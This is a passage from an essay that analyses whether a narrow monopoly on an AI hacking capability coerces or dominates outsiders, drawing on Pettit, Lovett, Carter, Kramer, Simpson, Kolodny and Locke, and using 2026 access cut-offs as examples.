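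When help is scarce, someone has to decide who gets it first, and that decision can greatly affect the risk each organisation runs. Suppose a holder can help 50 of 1,000 organisations each month, and each faces a 1 per cent monthly risk of a serious attack until its turn comes. The first 50 get help at once, while the last 50 wait 19 months and run a risk of about 17 per cent (1 − 0.99^19) over that time. Organisations near the end of the queue therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the holder, even though it has threatened nobody.

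Government involvement changed who decided on access, but the people affected still had no say. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations for wider access to Mythos, which the administration approved, and later added about 50 more. At some point officials asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, which it quickly did. Press reports identified the company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. When the government began to restore access to Mythos 5 in June, every organisation it approved was American.

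### Whether refusal is a threat

Whether denying access counts as a threat or a withheld benefit depends on Nozick's baseline. Paying customers of Fable lost something they already had, while a foreign bank that had never used Mythos only failed to get something new. The EU is a harder case because it had an offer of access but hardly any time to use it. A holder could exploit this baseline test by granting access one month at a time, so that every cut-off looked like a decision not to make another offer.

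The June order harmed the allies while Washington was pressuring a company, but it did not coerce them, because Washington asked nothing of them. But a holder that can cut off access can also attach conditions to restoring it. Woodward and Rogoyski call this "alignment diplomacy" and cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership on AI.

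We can use the compliance condition to work out when a target would accept such terms. Suppose a bank would lose 10 units by complying, and 4 units a month if it were cut off, until it found a substitute. The holder would cut the bank off 90 per cent of the time if it refused, since that is easy to do, and 10 per cent of the time even if it complied. Complying would therefore avoid an expected loss of 3.2 units (0.8 × 4) for each month the bank would need to find a substitute, so the bank would accept only if it needed more than about three months.

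| Time to find a substitute | Worth of the threat | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 3.2 | refuses |
| 3 months | 9.6 | refuses |
| 4 months | 12.8 | yields |
| 24 months | 76.8 | yields |

The holder's willingness to carry out the threat is hardly in doubt here, so its leverage depends mostly on how quickly customers can leave.

### When customers can leave

In June 2026 most of them could leave quickly. AI Frontiers judged the short-term damage to Europe modest because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and comparable to Fable, open models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. The exception was companies that wanted the best protection against hackers, which had no substitute. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are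 unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

Each cut-off also gives customers a reason to prepare for the next. Another CEPA article reports that European and Asian customers began to look for less erratic suppliers. If every cut-off permanently drove away a tenth of the remaining customers, the holder would have 48 per cent of its original customers after seven cut-offs (0.9^7). A holder that wants lasting influence should therefore use this power rarely, and mostly on customers who are unlikely to leave.

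The countries that keep relying on the holder are likely to be the weakest. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, offered its first services only in 2016, and few governments could have paid for it. Smaller countries now benefit because an ordinary phone can use signals from several systems, but they had to wait for richer countries to build them. Europe also has other ways to push back. AI Frontiers notes that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that American AI companies need foreign customers and more computing power than they have. A country that supplies nothing the holder needs cannot bargain this way.

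Governments can also cut off access to alternative suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and note that China could stop its companies from releasing future ones. In November the United States extended its controls on advanced chips to their remote use through data centres in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is meant to stop buyers from evading existing restrictions, but it also shows that a state can restrict what customers get from other suppliers if those suppliers depend on its technology. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of models they have lawfully obtained, along with the machines to run them. Nobody can switch off such a copy, though it will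 fall further behind newer models each year.

A narrow monopoly's ban on rival developers would prevent customers from switching to a rival, their main way to escape its leverage, from the start. The bank might not find a full substitute until the ban ended.

The founders could make up for some of this with a duty to serve. The charter might require the holder to protect anyone who met published conditions, and to give six months' notice before ending that protection. A bank that needed four months to arrange weaker tools, better backups and manual controls could then have them ready in time, though it would still be less well protected than before. But the holder would also need to be able to immediately cut off a customer that was using its model to attack a hospital. That would require an emergency exception, and the American government justified its June order as an emergency measure.

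## Whether power that is never used still wrongs people

Suppose the holder keeps its charter for fifty years, attacking nobody, making no demands and serving every customer it promised to serve. Critics can still object that everyone else has spent those years at the holder's mercy. Coercion requires a successful threat, but this objection doesn't depend on any threat, so evidence that threats often fail does not answer it.

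### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive the idea behind this objection, which he traces to ancient Rome. A kindly master might let his slave live where he likes and say what he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he depends on his master's permission, which the master could withdraw. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that, for the Romans, having a "boss" made someone unfree, however gentle the boss was.

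Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls the slave's condition domination. Someone dominates a person by having the power to interfere more or less at will in the choices that matter most in their society, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs. Interfering with a choice means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions has this power over their speech even if he never uses it.

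People do not need perfect protection to be free in this sense. Pettit's rough standard is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Social pressure can sometimes protect people enough without a law, though it would do little to restrain a holder that no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

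Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye can't be applied literally to states, and he is willing to assume that dominating a group matters only because of its effect on the group's members. A holder able to shut down a country's hospitals and telephones would easily have such an effect, though one able only to corrupt the finance ministry's statistics might not.

Pettit also distinguishes living under an agent that could interfere from facing the possibility that such an agent might appear. An AI project whose research may one day produce a way into every bank does not yet dominate the banks this way, though the more likely the discovery is, the more reason the banks have to worry. The domination begins once the staff know they have found a way in, even if they lock the discovery in a safe.

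### Lovett's three conditions

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett gives three conditions for domination. The weaker party depends on the relationship, in the sense that leaving it would bring loss or hardship. The other party has more power, and that power is arbitrary, which for Lovett means that no rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it.

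A narrow charter does little to reduce dependence on the holder. A hospital that uses the holder's model cannot easily stop, and a ban on rivals makes stopping harder. A country can escape the reach of a hacking tool only by disconnecting its computers, so the closest it can otherwise come is to improve its defences.

The imbalance of power depends on the target. Exclusive control gives the holder an advantage over everyone in one field, but Anthropic's advantage in hacking did not make it stronger than the American government in June 2026. A small state without chips or allies would lack that government's means of resisting.

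The charter is mainly meant to limit arbitrary power. Under Lovett's definition, it succeeds only if its rules are effective in practice. Keys held by others can constrain the staff, but the founders' own power is still arbitrary if they can rewrite the rules whenever they like.

Those who share this view of freedom, known as republicans (unrelated to the American party), disagree about who must constrain power. Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that some want the people exposed to power to control it, directly or indirectly, while others accept well-designed legal limits that someone else enforces. The second group might be satisfied with a strictly enforced charter that nine founders wrote without consulting a country outside the project. The first would want that country to have some control of its own, such as a veto over attacks on it.

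The objection from domination uses only three of the critics' five premises, namely HARM, NO ESCAPE and CHARTER FAILURE. It doesn't need CREDIBILITY or BREADTH because, on this view, a master dominates his slave even if the slave rightly believes he will never be punished, and even if the master never asks him for anything.

### How much the chance of interference matters

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that an ordinary idea of freedom, on which people are unfree when others make actions impossible for them, can explain what is wrong with most masters. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), Carter measures freedom by the combinations of actions a person can perform and how likely others are to prevent each combination. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to refuse or to walk away, but not both. Similarly, if a holder would shut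 down a state's ports 30 per cent of the time when the state changed its tax law, the state could do either, but would have only a 70 per cent chance of being able to both change the law and use its ports. If the holder would respond only one time in a thousand, the state would have lost almost no freedom.

Carter and Kramer claim that their account and Pettit's give nearly the same answers about who is freer than whom. This may be because unchecked power and actual interference usually occur together. But the two accounts can support different charters. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a hostile director will take over the holder and attack. Better vetting would halve the chance of getting such a director, while a lock that fails half the time would halve the chance that such a director succeeds. Either measure cuts the risk of a successful attack to 1 in 200, so Carter's method gives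 no reason to prefer either. Lovett and Pettit would prefer the lock because they want people to be protected if the powerful party turns hostile, however unlikely that is.

Caring about unlikely cases raises a problem, because they are everywhere. For example, any stranger on a railway platform could push someone off it. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman 2019) argues, against a related theory, that nobody can ever be free if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree. Pettit can reply that the stranger, unlike the kindly master, faces legal punishment. But someone must enforce the law, and the enforcer may be a new source of domination.

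### Whether every restraint creates a new master

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that this difficulty makes Pettit's ideal impossible. Citizens can avoid domination by the state only if they are able to resist it together. But a group strong enough to resist a state is also strong enough to overpower any one person. Each citizen therefore lives under the power of either the state or everybody else. Hobbes's regress concerned who could enforce limits on a ruler, whereas Simpson asks whether the enforcers would themselves become masters.

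Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two could do it together. Simpson argues that the slave still has reason to keep the masters happy and can still do as he likes only with their permission. Pettit cannot reply that the masters are unlikely to turn on the slave, because he rejected that reply in the case of a single master. Simpson concludes that freedom must always depend partly on other people's virtue.

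Lovett and Pettit reply that people have a power together only if they are in a position to use it. Two residents near a park may each want to attack a woman who jogs there, but they cannot do it together unless each knows what the other wants and both know of a plan. By contrast, suppose a black man enters a café in the segregated American South, and all the white customers know that if one orders him out, the others will help. They dominate him even if they let him finish his coffee. The citizens of a healthy democracy are ready to act together against a government that breaks the constitution, but not against a random neighbour, and anyone who proposed doing that would probably meet opposition.

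In his newer paper, Pettit answers another objection, from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, that citizens who can check the state could harm someone by ceasing to check it. Pettit compares citizens to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no corresponding plan to stop following them together.

This is a good defence of millions of citizens but a poor one of nine founding governments, which would know one another, meet regularly and have a voting procedure. They could agree in an afternoon to stop checking the holder. Simpson mentions a nuclear launch that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same instant. None of them can launch alone, but together they can. If the charter lets six founders authorise an attack, those six dominate outsiders by Lovett and Pettit's own test, even if they never vote for one.

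The founders could escape much of this charge by giving themselves only the power to stop the capability from being used. If they could withhold a key or shut down a data centre, but had no procedure for ordering an attack, they would restrain the holder without gaining a weapon. They would have to give up using the capability to punish a state that built bioweapons, and they would still have some power over any hospital that relied on the data centre for protection.

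### Being someone's inferior

Kolodny believes that republicans have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls concern about domination an "unstable amalgam" of worries about invasion and about social hierarchy. In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), he suggests that some common complaints make sense only as complaints about being another person's inferior. He thinks people can be inferior in power, authority or regard, according to a 2024 review of his book *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

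Some inferiority is harmless. Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority* gives the example of a student and a teacher. Kolodny lists "tempering factors" that make a hierarchy less objectionable, such as being brief, narrow in scope or easy to leave. A narrow charter would limit the hierarchy's scope, but a legal monopoly would make it harder to leave and probably longer-lasting.

On Kolodny's account, only natural persons can rank above or below one another, so an international body cannot be anybody's superior. Outsiders would have to direct their complaint at the officials who decide what the body does. Kolodny also requires the hierarchy to show in people's conduct or attitudes. As Pettit summarises him, the stronger person must use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker person must submit to it.

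Pettit thinks this makes the wrong too easy to remove. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it through goodwill and regret, without any change in the law. Nora would also be partly to blame for her inferiority if she was not defiant. Similarly, a small state that was polite to a body able to black out its cities could be accused of causing its own inferiority.

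Kolodny's account handles control of access better. He imagines a society in which drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but not to black ones. Refusing a lift does not seem to interfere with anyone's choice, so it is hard to call it domination. But white people still have an advantage over black people in getting others to help them. A holder that always repaired certain countries' software first would give those countries a similar advantage over the others, without touching the others' computers.

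### Three holders compared

The accounts disagree most clearly about three holders, none of which has ever made a threat.

| Holder | Pettit | Carter and Kramer | Kolodny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cannot attack without six of nine founders | the staff do not dominate outsiders, but the founders together do | little freedom lost if six founders would almost never agree | the founders' leaders may rank above outsiders, less so if the same rules apply to both |
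| could attack alone but almost certainly won't | dominates | almost no freedom lost | no inferiority unless officials welcome their power or outsiders submit |
| never asks for anything, but targets defer in advance | dominates if it could interfere at will | freedom lost if it would really punish a refusal | inferiority, because the targets submit |

Carter's verdict on the holder that needs consent depends on how independent the founders are, because an attack is more likely if they vote as a bloc. Pettit's verdict doesn't change, because six founders have the power whether or not they vote as a bloc.

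Kramer's well-known example of a holder that could attack but won't is a giant. As Simpson describes it, the giant has overwhelming strength but lives apart from his neighbours, foraging and meditating. Kramer grants that the giant dominates them but denies that he makes them less free. He and Pettit therefore agree that the power exists but disagree about its effect on the people exposed to it. An AI holder would be less reassuring than the giant because its directors would change. Even a 1 in 1,000 risk of attack each year adds up to about 5 per cent over fifty years (1 − 0.999^50), so someone who judges by probability has to decide how far ahead to look.

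Carter mentions that some philosophers favor defining freedom by plain facts because people can then agree on who is unfree before they argue about whether it matters. The same order helps here. Engineers and inspectors can find out whether the staff could launch an attack without permission, but their findings cannot settle the moral question of whether that ability wrongs a person who will never be attacked. Someone might also be wronged even if nobody deserves blame. Pettit notes that a complaint about domination can be a reason to rebuild an institution without being an accusation. The founders might have set up the monopoly for excellent reasons and still owe outsiders a say in it.

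### Deference that nobody asked for

In 1937, the political scientist Carl Friedrich named the third holder's kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia entry, reports his argument that one party may comply with another's preferences because it anticipates a reward or punishment. For example, a small state's ministers might drop a plan to investigate the holder's finances because they fear slower repairs to the country's software, and the holder might never learn of the plan.

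Carter thinks this restricts the ministers' freedom as much as a spoken threat would, provided the holder really would have slowed the repairs. If the ministers were wrong about that, the holder influenced them without making them less free. Pettit quotes Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power", which suggests that even a mistaken fear can strengthen the holder. An honest holder could reduce such fears by publishing the order in which it makes repairs and letting outsiders check it.

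Anticipated reactions are very hard to observe because there is no demand, refusal or punishment to record. The ministers may tell the public, and even one another, that the investigation would have cost too much.

A researcher could look for deference in voting records instead. Suppose that states relying on the holder voted with it at the United Nations 60 per cent of the time before the monopoly and 75 per cent afterwards, while states with strong defences of their own went from 60 to 68 per cent. The extra 7 percentage points might reflect deference or gratitude for protection that works, or the dependent states might be poorer and want the founders' aid. Cabinet papers would be better evidence, as would a sudden change in a state's votes soon after it found another supplier. Without such evidence, critics who treat every friendly vote as submission are guessing, and so are defenders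 who take the lack of threats to mean that nobody is afraid.

### Polecats and lions

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke attacked the idea that people should escape the dangers of life without government by submitting to an absolute ruler. He wrote that people who did this would be foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe letting lions devour them. He also thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 men acting separately. By the same reasoning, a country that fears many hackers should be more afraid of one body whose AI monopoly lets it out-hack them all.

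Defenders of exclusive control answer that some AI capabilities would make individuals as dangerous as the absolute ruler Locke feared. Each of Locke's 100,000 men could do only limited harm, and his neighbours could usually stop him. If each man had a pathogen that nobody could stop, leaving them all alone would put everyone at the mercy of every one of them. Pettit's theory supports the defenders on this point. He holds that domination would be widespread without law, because the strong could interfere with the weak as they pleased, so he wants a state to take that power away from the strong.

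If a sole holder had a 2 per cent chance each year of attacking a given country, an attack would be more likely with fifty independent holders once each had more than about a 0.04 per cent chance. In terms of domination, fifty unchecked holders look worse than one, though they might restrain one another through fear of retaliation, while a sole holder has no equal to fear. The threat of retaliation is little use against a fanatic with a contagious pathogen, so the defence of exclusive control is strongest for weapons design. It is weaker for hacking, where patches and backups can limit the harm that many of the holders could do.

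If spreading the capability would be worse than monopoly, that justifies controlling it, but does not by itself justify a controller that answers only to its founders. Locke wanted a government that ruled by settled, published laws and that the people could resist if it betrayed their trust, not a return to the state of nature. A country outside the project could accept that the monopoly had made it safer and still object that it had no vote, no veto and no court in which to challenge the holder.
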